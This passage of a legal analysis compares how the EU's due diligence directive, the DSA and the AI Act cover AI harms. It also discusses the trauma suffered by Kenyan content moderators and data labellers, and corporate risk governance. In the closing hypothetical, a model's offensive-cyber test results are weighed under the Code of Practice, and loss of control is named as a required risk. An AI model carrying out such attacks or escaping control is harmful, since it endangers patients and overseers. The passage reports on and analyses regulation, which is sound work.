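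The protection has gaps, though. Trade secret law covers information that is commercially valuable because it is secret. A weakness in the company's own security might well qualify, but a dangerous recipe that the model produced fits less naturally, since the reason for hiding it is public safety.

Under Article 5(3) of the CSDDD, nobody can force a business partner to disclose classified information or anything that would endanger a state's essential security interests. This rule protects suppliers when a company questions them, but it does not protect the company when the public asks it for information. The 2026 amendments let companies omit security-sensitive information from their sustainability reports, which are a separate obligation under EU accounting law.

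A developer could also abuse the discretion by labelling every embarrassing test result a security matter. Written reasons help a little, but outsiders cannot easily judge whether a secret is dangerous without seeing it. Article 13 partly solves this by requiring a company that cannot consult stakeholders effectively to consult experts as well. Independent specialists could examine the prompts under a confidentiality agreement and tell the affected groups whether the company's account was accurate.

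If a national authority nevertheless demanded that the developer publish the prompts, the developer's duties under the two laws would actually conflict. The developer could invoke Article 1(3) and argue that its AI Act duty to protect the model is more specific, but it would still have to persuade a court that the two laws pursue the same objectives here. Even if it won, it could withhold only the dangerous details and would have to consult people about everything else.

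### What guidance or a ruling could settle

The Commission must issue CSDDD guidelines by July 2027 on how to carry out due diligence under Articles 5 to 16. The guidelines don't have to cover the precedence clause in Article 1, but the Commission may include it, and BIICL's request gives it a reason to. Guidance for particular industries, which could include AI, has no deadline. Advice on sharing information while protecting trade secrets is due by 26 July 2028, a year before companies' duties begin.

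Good guidelines could solve most of the practical problems. They could confirm that a company may reuse an AI Act or DSA assessment, list what it must add for the CSDDD, and show how to consult people about a danger without revealing how to cause it. For ChatGPT, the Commission could state whether the designation covers chat and which AI Act duties it considers "corresponding". The Commission must also evaluate the DSA by 17 November 2027, and has said that advances in generative AI may lead it to reconsider whether the law's definitions still work.

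Only the courts can give a binding answer on whether the Lidl defence applies to due diligence, how similar two laws' objectives have to be, and whether a company can rely on recital 118 against the Commission. A ruling on the CSDDD is probably years away. In both Italian cases, more than six years passed between the fine and the CJEU's judgment. If a national authority penalised its first company in 2030 and the case moved at the same pace, the CJEU would rule in about 2036.

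A court could consider Recital 118 much sooner, because companies can challenge the Commission's decisions directly before the EU's General Court. The fashion retailer Zalando contested its designation under the DSA and lost in September 2025, less than two and a half years after the Commission designated it. If the Commission fined OpenAI under the AI Act for a risk that OpenAI had already assessed under the DSA, the court could give a first ruling on a similar challenge before the end of the decade.

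## Which rights and harms each law covers

Two laws can duplicate or displace each other only where they cover the same harm. The CSDDD, the DSA and the AI Act all protect human rights, but they draw those rights from different documents and protect people in different places. A company may therefore have to examine some harms under all three laws, others under just one, and others not at all.

### The CSDDD's list and its test for other rights

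Human rights treaties bind states, so a law that applies them to companies has to specify which rights a company can abuse. The CSDDD lists them in an annex of sixteen entries, most of which refer to particular treaty articles. In the European Union's consolidated text, the entries include the right to life, privacy, freedom of thought, fair working conditions and freedom of association, as well as bans on child labour, forced labour and unequal treatment in employment. The list suits mines and factories better than chatbots, since it omits freedom of expression, the right to vote, equality outside employment and any general right to health for adults.

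An unlisted right can still count if it appears in one of the treaties the annex names. These are the two main UN human rights covenants, the Convention on the Rights of the Child and eight core labour conventions. The harm must then meet three conditions:

1. A company is able to abuse the right.
2. The abuse directly impairs a legal interest that the treaties protect.
3. The company could reasonably have foreseen the risk, given its business, its chain of activities, its industry and where it operates.

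Suppose a company sells moderation software that keeps deleting lawful criticism of a government. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression, companies can silence people, and the deletions directly affect the speakers. If users had complained about earlier versions, the company could have foreseen the problem. The right to a fair trial would be harder to bring under the due diligence directive, because states run the courts.

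The third condition, foreseeability, matters for AI because models often do things their developers did not expect. It does not apply to listed rights, so an unforeseeable threat to life can still be an adverse impact under the directive. Free speech is not a listed right, so a threat to it can be an adverse impact only if it was foreseeable.

The Commission can update the annex's treaty references, but only lawmakers can add a wholly new right, such as the right to vote. In its 2031 report on the directive, the Commission must consider whether the annex needs changing.

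### The Charter, and harm outside the EU

Article 34 of the DSA covers the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, and names seven in particular: human dignity, private and family life, personal data, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, the rights of the child, and consumer protection. The article also covers social harms, such as harms to elections and public health, and for these nobody has to show that a company abused a right.

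The AI Act also protects Charter rights, and its definition of systemic risk includes harm to "fundamental rights" without listing any. A risk of such harm is systemic only if it also meets the definition's other conditions, most importantly that it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

The laws differ most in where they protect people. The CSDDD defines harm as an impact "on persons" and does not limit where they live, so it covers a miner in Congo as well as an office worker in Dublin. The DSA covers systemic risks "in the Union", and Article 55 of the AI Act covers those "at Union level".

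If a platform's algorithm spreads calls for ethnic violence in a country outside the EU, the DSA does not require the platform to assess the effects there. The CSDDD arguably would, because the algorithm is part of the company's own operations and its annex lists the right to life. This territorial limit matters less for AI models, since a developer usually sells much the same model everywhere. A safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent to users in the EU will probably also work for users elsewhere.

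### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It exempts AI used in critical infrastructure. Parliament had wanted the duty to cover nearly all users of high-risk systems.

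According to Filodiritto, the assessment must cover the planned use, how long and how often the organisation will use the system, the people at risk, staff oversight, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation then reports the results to the authority that supervises AI products. These duties start at the same time as the other rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which is 2 December 2027 according to National Law Review.

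Article 27 requires an assessment but does not define how much harm to rights is too much, or set out how to weigh one right against another. Filodiritto also points out that the organisation using the system had no part in designing it and so has to rely on the provider's documentation.

A bank might therefore discover that its credit-scoring software disadvantages immigrants and be unable to fix it. The software's maker must also manage risks under Article 9 of the AI Act, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. If the bias comes from a general-purpose model the maker bought, the maker may not be able to fix it either. So it matters whether the model's developer has to look for such bias, which was the subject of a long dispute over the Code of Practice.

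### How discrimination left the Code's compulsory list

The final Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These four are what remained of a longer list. Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists six types of risk in the first draft, including large-scale illegal discrimination.

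The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, kept discrimination on the compulsory list. It gave the example of a biased model built into many applications, which then all discriminate in the same way. Privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent were on a second list, which developers had to consider when looking for further systemic risks.

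*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) describes how the third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to the second list and made that whole list optional. Under that draft, developers had to set risk tiers, including a level they considered unacceptable, only for the four remaining dangers.

The independent experts who drafted the Code gave three reasons. They said the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the DSA and EU data protection law. They also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Finally, they read the AI Act as covering only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The chairs restated this view alongside the final Code, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*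 page.

The drafters' approach also has a practical argument in its favor. A developer can test whether its model helps with a pathogen without knowing who will use the model, but whether the model discriminates in hiring depends partly on what an employer asks it to do and how much weight a recruiter gives the answer.

### The critics' case

The fullest legal reply is *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group. CDT notes that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, and that recital 110 gives bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. The Act also counts some breaches of rights as serious incidents, which developers must report. It would be odd to require developers to report such harms without ever requiring them to look for them beforehand.

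CDT also doubts that other laws fill the gap. Article 27 leaves out most private companies, and the DSA applies only if the developer also runs a very large platform or search engine. Data protection authorities decide case by case whether their rules cover a model. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that the developer is often the only one who can clean the training data. Researchers found child abuse material in the image dataset LAION-5B only because its makers had published the dataset.

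In a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups object to using companies' frameworks as the model for the Code. They found that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child abuse material. If the companies had neglected these risks, a Code that copied their frameworks would neglect them too.

The hardest question is what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means. A systemic risk must meet that condition, and reach is one way for a risk to have a significant impact on the market. The wording therefore does not quite support the letter's claim that a model's reach is enough to make a risk systemic, and the drafters' reading is better on this point.

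They have not applied it consistently, though. Manipulation stayed on the compulsory list while discrimination was removed, even though weaker models can also write persuasive propaganda. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers, which suggests that some discrimination gets worse as models improve. The research doesn't show that discrimination is unique to the most advanced models, but manipulation isn't unique to them either.

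*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* faults the AI Act itself for treating large-scale discrimination or manipulation as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. It finds no good reason for this limit and argues that the DSA identifies systemic risk better. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, likewise argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible and uncertain legal category.

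### What the final Code requires

The final Code, from July 2025, partly reversed this. Measure 2.1 requires developers to list risks that might be systemic, including risks to fundamental rights. They must draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They then analyse the listed risks and decide which are systemic. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the four specified dangers as a mandatory minimum, to which developers add any other systemic risks they identify through this process.

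Developers must now consider risks to rights, but they may conclude that none is systemic. If a developer decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must test the model for it, set acceptance criteria and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. It can avoid these steps by deciding that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities, which gives developers a reason to read the definition of systemic risk narrowly.

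The AI Office can disagree with a developer's reading. Article 55 of the AI Act places a binding duty on developers to assess "possible systemic risks", which the voluntary Code cannot narrow. If a court held that large-scale discrimination was a systemic risk, every provider of a systemic-risk model would have to assess it, including those that had not signed the Code.

Lawmakers have since dealt with part of the problem by banning AI systems that generate child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. It covers finished systems, so it does not directly require the developer of an underlying model to check the model's training data.

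### Five harms under the three laws

The table covers a company large enough to fall under the CSDDD, at a time when all the duties apply. "Yes" means that the wording of the law or the Code covers the harm, and "arguable" means that coverage depends on interpretation.

| Harm | CSDDD | AI Act | DSA (designated services only) | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination in hiring** | Yes | Yes for hiring software; arguable for the model beneath it | Yes | Bias that comes from the model |
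| **Election manipulation** | Arguable | Yes, if large-scale | Yes | Elections outside the EU |
| **A user's suicide after chatbot use** | Arguable | Arguable as a systemic risk | Yes, as part of a wider risk to wellbeing | Chatbots from small companies |
| **Forced labour at a supplier** | Yes | No | No | Companies below the CSDDD's thresholds |
| **Mass-casualty attack aided by a model** | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Specialised biology models |

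The three laws overlap most on discrimination in hiring. If a very large jobs platform used AI to rank applicants, its owner could have to examine the same bias under all of them. The protected groups differ slightly. The CSDDD's annex mentions race, colour, sex, religion, political opinion, and national or social origin, and the Charter adds age, disability and sexual orientation, among others. The annex introduces its list with "in particular", so it may cover other groups too, and a company would be unwise to ignore software that marks down older applicants.

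**Election manipulation** falls under both the DSA and the Code. The Code covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so it would not cover a few misleading answers about polling hours. The DSA could cover them if they were part of a wider effect on an election.

It is much less certain that the CSDDD covers harm to elections. A company that knowingly sent voters to the wrong polling place would probably meet the test for rights not listed in the annex, but it is harder to say that a persuasive chatbot directly impairs anyone's right to vote. An argument based on freedom of thought, which the annex does list, might be stronger. The CSDDD may be the only one of the three laws that applies to an election in Kenya or Brazil, and only if one of these arguments succeeds.

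A user's suicide could fall under the CSDDD if the company "abused" the right to life, and a single death would be enough. The annex gives only one example of such abuse, in which a company's security guards kill someone because the company failed to instruct or control them. A company that failed to control its own chatbot is in a somewhat similar position, especially if its tests had shown the chatbot encouraging self-harm. But the user also makes a choice, and a court might not see the death as the company's doing.

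Under the AI Act, one suicide is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, but a pattern of deaths might, and the Code lists public mental health among its examples. The provider of a systemic-risk model may still have to report a single death as a serious incident if the AI directly or indirectly led to it. The Act's ban on manipulative AI could also apply if the chatbot used deceptive techniques to push the user towards suicide.

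The DSA covers serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing, but only designated services must assess it, and they assess the risk across the service rather than individual deaths. A start-up that builds a companion chatbot on another company's model could have too few users for the DSA, too little revenue for the CSDDD and no model of its own to assess under Article 55 of the AI Act. If the chatbot is not a high-risk system either, none of the three laws would require the start-up to assess the danger of suicide.

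**Forced labour at a supplier** is the clearest case for the CSDDD, which covers it in any country. The systemic-risk duties in the AI Act and the DSA do not apply, because they concern what a model can do and how a platform affects its users. The CSDDD is therefore also the main law of the three for protecting the working conditions of people who label training data.

**A mass-casualty attack** falls most clearly under the AI Act. The Code covers models that significantly lower the barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and recital 110 of the Act mentions the same danger. The DSA's references to public security and public health are broad enough to cover a designated chatbot that helps someone make such weapons, though people usually read them with harmful content in mind.

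The CSDDD argument is weaker than in the suicide case. Deaths on this scale would be extremely severe, but the company neither employs the attacker nor supplies them under contract, except perhaps as an ordinary user. A claimant would have to argue that the company itself abused the right to life by deciding to release the model. That reading is reasonable if the company knew what the model could do, but no court has tested it.

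The AI Act also has a gap, because its duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds the Act ambiguous about biological models, but argues that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, meets many of the Act's criteria. It also argues that recital 110 shows lawmakers were thinking beyond models that handle human language. The Commission's rule of thumb suggests otherwise, because it refers to models that generate language, images or video. If that view prevails, the provider of a chatbot with some knowledge of virology could have heavier duties than the provider of a specialised tool that is better at designing dangerous proteins.

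## Workers who label data and moderate content

AI models and online platforms depend on people who label training data and moderate posts, but the AI Act and the DSA contain very few rules on how companies must treat these workers. Their treatment is therefore a good test of whether the due diligence directive, which covers the whole company, adds anything to laws about models and platforms.

Data annotators label text, images and audio so that a model can learn from them. They might outline every pedestrian in a street scene, transcribe speech or rate a chatbot's answers. Content moderators review posts that users or software have flagged and decide whether the posts break a platform's rules. Technology companies often buy both kinds of work from an outsourcing firm, which hires and pays the workers. The technology company decides what the workers must do and may supply the software they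 use.

The best-documented example is Meta's use of Sama, an outsourcing firm with a large centre in Nairobi. Sama moderated Facebook posts there until Meta decided in January 2023 to close the operation and moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. Sama also labelled data for Meta, including footage from its Ray-Ban smart glasses. Meta ended that contract in April 2026, and allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* reports that 1,108 workers received redundancy notices. By November Sama was winding down altogether, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

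### Pay, pace and trauma

Most of the recent evidence comes from workers who are suing. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026), a review of court records for a Kenyan newspaper, reports that the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), generalised anxiety or major depression. Of the workers evaluated, 81% had severe or extremely severe PTSD, with symptoms that lasted at least a year after they left the job. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication. The doctor concluded that the main cause was their work, which exposed them daily to videos of murder, suicide and child abuse.

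These figures don't measure how common PTSD is among moderators in general, because the people worst affected have the most reason to join a lawsuit and there is no comparison group. The figures do show that the work can severely harm many people at one site, which is enough to justify a closer look under any due diligence law.

The workers also describe conditions that could make the harm worse. Moderators had 70 seconds, and later 50, to judge each item. Many had signed confidentiality agreements that kept them from telling even a therapist what they had seen. Their medical cover was about 50,000 Kenyan shillings, or roughly $390.

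Moderators in Kenya say they earned about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 for moderators in other countries. Their hourly figure roughly matches the $414 a month some of them reported in ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Odongo also gives a monthly figure of 21,000 shillings, about $163, which is far too low for full-time work at $2.20 an hour and may refer to a different job or only part of the pay. The comparison with other countries ignores differences in living costs, so a better test is whether the pay covers a decent life in Nairobi. According to Tech-ish, Sama says its teams had living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners.

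Annotators can see equally disturbing material. HapaKenya (2026) summarises a Swedish and Kenyan press investigation in which Sama's annotators described footage from Meta's glasses that included people in bathrooms, bank card details, pornography, and conversations about crime. One labelling contract can therefore harm both the workers and the people in the footage, who may not know they were filmed.

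### The court cases

Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama had recruited to moderate Facebook, sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi in May 2022. He alleges forced labour, human trafficking and union busting, and says the job advertisements did not mention disturbing content. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying colleagues. His demands include compensation, the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own staff, and an independent human rights audit of the Nairobi office, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*.

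A second group, originally 183 moderators, sued in March 2023 after losing their jobs. They say Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. In June 2023 a judge called Meta their "true employer" in an interim ruling, partly because the moderators reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), Foxglove, a British group that supports the claimants, said the decision was probably the first of its kind in the world. The judge also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological care.

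Progress since then has been slow. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes a failed mediation in 2023 and the court's refusal that December to hold Meta in contempt. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company based in the United States and Ireland, but lost on appeal in September 2024. The appeal court did not decide whether Meta had mistreated anyone.

In April 2026 the labour court summoned a Meta executive and several of Sama's witnesses for cross-examination in the two cases, which it has joined. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for a hearing date. Four years after Motaung sued, the court had not decided who was responsible for the moderators' working conditions.

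A newer case concerns AI more directly. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that 30 former Sama workers who labelled Meta's data, some of it from the smart glasses, are seeking 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million). They also want the court to strike down their confidentiality agreements. Odongo gives the same sum for the claim by the older group of almost 190 moderators. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the moderators' claims and say they had mental health professionals on site.

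There is much less information about Ghana. Tech-ish says that Meta's moderation work reportedly moved to Accra, the capital, through the outsourcing company Teleperformance. In April 2025 lawyers announced that they were preparing claims for moderators there.

### Why the CSDDD appears to cover this work

Data labelling fits easily into the upstream chain of activities, since developers cannot train many models without it. Content moderation seems to fit too, even though it happens after the platform has launched, because the chain also covers work for "the provision of services" and a platform needs moderators for as long as it provides its service. No court has yet confirmed either point.

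A subcontractor of the labelling firm would also count as a business partner. The directive defines an indirect business partner as an entity that has no contract with the company but performs operations related to its products or services. Freelancers who label data through an online marketplace are a harder case, because the definition refers to an "entity" and a self-employed person may not be one. The marketplace would usually qualify, and the developer would have to look at how it treats the freelancers.

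### One annotation contract under the directive

Suppose that in 2030 a company in scope pays a Nairobi firm with 1,500 employees to label footage from smart glasses.

The company begins with **scoping**, when it can easily find the Kenyan lawsuits and press reports. It must also consider how well Kenya enforces the relevant law. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal troubles to the country's president, which the company might note here. Still, it might not examine the contract further. It makes glasses, so it also buys metals from mines where people die, and it could rank those deaths above the trauma of a thousand annotators.

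If the contract qualifies for an in-depth assessment, the directive's limit on questioning smaller partners applies to this supplier. The limit matters less here than it would for a clothing factory, because a technology company whose own software runs the work knows how many clips each person watches and how fast. The software cannot show how the workers are coping, so the company would have to talk to them. It should first release them from any confidentiality agreement that stops them from answering.

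Psychological injury falls under the annex's right to fair working conditions, which includes health and safety at work. The annex also covers the privacy of the people filmed.

The company must then try to prevent further harm, where relevant by changing its purchasing practices and the design of its product. It could filter out bathroom footage before anyone in Nairobi sees it. It could also pay for a slower pace. Under a contract with the moderators' 50-second limit and alleged wage of $2.20 an hour, each clip would cost about 3.1 cents in wages. Going back to 70 seconds would raise that by 40%, to about 4.3 cents. The buyer could absorb that increase, but a supplier bidding on price could hardly do so. A clause requiring the supplier to protect mental health would achieve little if the price were still based on 50 seconds per clip.

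An annotator or a union could also bring a complaint directly to the company, without going through the employer that controls the workers' jobs. In March 2026 Sama told staff to report any journalist's question to a manager and not to answer it. Workers in that position would trust a complaints procedure only if it guaranteed confidentiality.

If nothing else works, the company may have to suspend the contract. It must then give reasonable notice, take steps to limit the effects and keep the decision under review. The company may continue with the supplier without risking a penalty as long as a stronger prevention plan can reasonably be expected to succeed.

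Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports that Meta ended the contract about two months after annotators' accounts of the footage appeared. The workers who had described the problem were among those at risk of losing their jobs. Under the directive, a company that suspended a contract because of harm would have to consider those job losses first. This requirement is useful, but a company could avoid it by citing ordinary commercial reasons. The directive's rules on suspension do not stop a company from ending a contract for such reasons, and outsiders would find it difficult to prove that the stated reason was false.

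The final step is **remedy**, which the company owes only if it caused the harm alone or jointly with its supplier. A company that set the pace, chose the footage and ran the software would struggle to argue that its supplier acted alone. This matters because a supplier that has been liquidated, as Sama has, cannot pay for years of therapy. Even a company that shares responsibility owes remedy only in proportion to its part in the harm. If the company was half responsible and the supplier is insolvent, the workers might recover only half.

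### What the AI Act and the DSA require

The AI Act treats labelling as a matter of data quality. Article 10 lists annotation and labelling among the data practices that providers of high-risk systems must manage, so that the data suit the system's purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must document where they got their data and how they prepared them. Under these rules, a developer would have reason to worry about a 50-second limit if it led to wrong labels, but not if tired, traumatised workers still labelled accurately.

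Safety work can increase workers' exposure to violent or sexual material, because a developer that wants to stop its model from producing such material may need people to label examples of it.

The DSA deals with these workers more directly. Very large platforms must consider how their moderation systems affect systemic risk, and they may have to add staff or speed up decisions. Article 42 also requires them to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and what training and support those moderators receive. This information is useful, but a platform can comply even if it reports that support is poor. The figures are broken down by official EU language, so a moderator in Nairobi who reviews Amharic posts for users in Ethiopia would not appear in them.

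Pressure for faster moderation could make moderators' jobs worse. A platform can meet the DSA by making its existing moderators work faster, but the CSDDD would constrain that option. Hiring more moderators can meet both laws.

### French and German law

National due diligence laws have done little for these workers so far. France's 2017 law lets affected people and campaigners sue large French companies over harm abroad. Bogart's *Death by Omnibus?* counts at least 13 actions by mid-2025, including ones against a banking group and the oil company TotalEnergies. The closest case to data work involves the French company Teleperformance. In 2019 the union federation UNI and the legal group Sherpa sent it a formal notice under the law over workers' rights at its call centres abroad. The notice did not concern content moderation, but the same law could cover Teleperformance's moderators in Accra.

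Germany's supply chain law also applies to foreign companies with large enough branches in the country, and allows fines of up to €8 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. It has not produced a prominent case about data workers. In 2025 the governing parties agreed to abolish the law and to suspend fines except for grave abuses, so it is unlikely to become the main test of how due diligence rules apply to these workers.

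### Who remains outside

The directive could still help some data workers after the 2026 cuts to its scope, because a handful of very large buyers have unusual power over the industry. According to allAfrica, Kenya's outsourcing sector depends on a small number of global clients, and if one of them paid for a slower pace, it could improve conditions for a thousand people at once. Such pressure can benefit workers at suppliers of Meta or Google, but not annotators whose only customers are start-ups. Many AI start-ups that buy labelled data are far below the directive's thresholds, and most labelling firms are also too small to be covered.

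A more serious objection is that questionnaires and audits miss the people at the bottom of the chain. A supplier has an incentive to overstate the counselling it provides. Workers who fear dismissal may repeat its claims to an auditor, and auditors will not visit subcontractors that nobody has disclosed. The directive allows better methods, including independent reports, direct consultation with suppliers' employees and unions, and complaints. A company could also compare the supplier's answers with its own records of how long workers spent on each clip.

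All of these methods work best where workers have already organised or journalists have already investigated. Nairobi's moderators founded a union, sued and talked to the press, so a company scoping its suppliers today could not plausibly overlook them. If the work moves to a new city, the scoping exercise will have almost no public record to rely on. Norway's due diligence law partly addresses this problem by letting anyone ask a company how it deals with harm in its supply chain. In 2024 the Norwegian authority fined a retailer 450,000 kroner for twice ignoring such requests. A similar right in the EU would let a union in Accra ask a platform which firms moderate its posts before anyone there had filed a lawsuit.

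## Who inside the company is responsible

A complaint from a moderator in Accra or a worrying test result from a company's own engineers changes little unless someone inside the company has the job of dealing with it and enough power to do so. The DSA has the most detailed rules on who that person is. The Code of Practice has similar rules for AI developers, but signing it is voluntary. The due diligence directive leaves the choice almost entirely to the company.

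### The DSA's compliance function

Article 41 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the provider of a designated service to set up a compliance function, made up of one or more officers who monitor whether the company obeys the DSA. They must be independent of the teams that run the service, and their head must be a senior manager with distinct responsibility for compliance.

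The head of compliance reports directly to the "management body", the company's top leadership, such as its board of directors. The head may also warn that body about systemic risks and breaches of the law. *DSA Recital 99* justifies this arrangement by citing the complexity of these companies' systems and the risks those systems pose to society.

Compliance officers organise the yearly audit, advise staff and cooperate with regulators. Their hardest task is ensuring that the company identifies and reduces its systemic risks as the DSA requires. They can't do this alone, because other people control the engineers and the product.

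The board must approve and review the company's risk policies at least once a year, spend enough time on risk management, take an active part in decisions about it and provide adequate resources.

The company may not remove the head of compliance without the board's prior approval. This stops a product manager from getting rid of a critic. But Article 41 does not limit the board's reasons for agreeing or protect other compliance officers. EU data protection law goes further by forbidding a company to dismiss its data protection officer for doing the job.

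### The Code of Practice's four roles

Commitment 8 of the Code, whose full text Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, requires developers to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. It presumes that a developer has done so if it assigns four roles in this way:

- A board committee, or an independent council, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
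- The executives who run research or products are responsible for managing the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board or council whether the whole process is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

The second role usefully adds to the DSA's model because a head of research can redesign a training run, while a compliance officer can usually only object to it. A small developer may give the oversight role mainly to one board member, which saves money but is a weak safeguard if the company has one of the world's most capable models.

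Boards must also check whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that has to compete with product teams for computing power may not finish its tests before a launch.

Finally, developers must promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code gives examples of good signs, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use. These are only examples, so a developer could point to other evidence.

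All of this applies only to developers that sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Commitment 8. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Euronews (2025) reported that its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan has a point about this commitment, since the four duties in Article 55 of the Act do not mention boards or risk officers. Meta must have an independent compliance function for Facebook and Instagram, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models do not expressly require one for its AI models. Meta has promised the White House that it will form an internal safety team, but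 that commitment is voluntary, as the Code is.

### Article 7 of the due diligence directive

Article 7 of the CSDDD could require an AI developer to build due diligence into its procedure for releasing models, because the article covers all relevant company policies. The due diligence policy must describe how the company does this and how it checks that people follow its code of conduct.

Article 7 does not specify who approves the policy, who carries it out or whom that person reports to. It also creates no personal duty for directors, because lawmakers dropped the directors' duties the Commission had proposed. A company could comply by giving the work to a sustainability team that never meets the people who decide on launches.

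The directive's consolidated text does not list Article 7 among the core provisions that member states must leave unchanged. They could therefore add stricter rules, such as requiring the boards of companies they supervise to approve the due diligence policy.

The directive requires a company to consult its employees and their representatives before it adopts its due diligence policy, and the company can't replace this with consultation through an industry group. Neither Article 41 of the DSA nor Commitment 8 of the Code requires such a consultation. Engineers could use the consultation to ask for a formal right to challenge a launch.

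| | DSA, Article 41 | Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | CSDDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Compliance function separate from operations | Monitoring executive does not run research or products | No rule |
| **Reporting line** | Head of compliance reports directly to the board | Assurance goes to the board or an independent body | No rule |
| **Board approval** | Board approves and reviews risk policies every year | Board or independent body oversees the process; the company decides who approves its Framework | No rule |
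| **Protection from dismissal** | Board must approve removal of the head | No special protection for the monitoring executive | No special protection for due diligence staff |
| **Whistleblowing** | No rule in Article 41 | Not retaliating is one sign of a healthy culture | EU whistleblower law covers breaches |

The Code's column describes the arrangement that it presumes to be adequate, and a developer may choose another.

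### An officer who objects to a launch

Suppose in 2030 a company under all three laws wants to let its chatbot write and run computer code without supervision. The chatbot is a designated service, and the company has signed the Code. In tests, the model broke into a copy of a hospital's network in 3 of 20 attempts (15%), which is below the company's own limit of 20%. The chief executive wants to launch in three weeks, and the head of compliance objects.

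Under the DSA, the company would probably have to assess such a major new function before launch. The head of compliance can take the objection directly to the board, which must be actively involved in the decision. The objection does not block the launch, but if the board goes ahead without adequate safeguards, the company breaches Article 35.

To go ahead under the Code, the company must stay within its limit by a safety margin that allows for the weaknesses of its tests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The officer's best argument is therefore that the company has run too few tests to be confident that the model is below its limit. With only 20 attempts, a measured rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The company could run more tests, add safeguards or raise the limit, though it would have to justify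 a higher limit to the AI Office.

Giving a model new tools can also change its abilities enough to require an updated Model Report. If so, the company must finish a full risk assessment and the update before the launch. The AI Office gets access to the report within five business days after the company approves it internally, so access could come after the launch. The Code does not require the report to mention that the head of compliance objected, though the company must keep a record of its key decisions and show it to the AI Office on request.

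If the AI Office disagreed with the launch, it could require the company to reduce the risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office could do the same if the company had not signed the Code, but would then have no agreed text on who should have reviewed the launch.

Under the CSDDD, the next step depends largely on the company's own policy. If the policy requires a human rights review for every launch, the company has to carry one out, and the review should cover the threat to hospital patients' lives. The officer could also submit a "notification". Anyone with information about possible harm may submit one, anonymously or confidentially. The company does not have to reply, but a written warning would make it hard for the company to claim later that nobody could have identified the danger.

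None of the three gives the officer a veto over the launch. The Code comes closest to blocking it, but only because the test results might not meet a limit the company set for itself.

### Taking the objection outside the company

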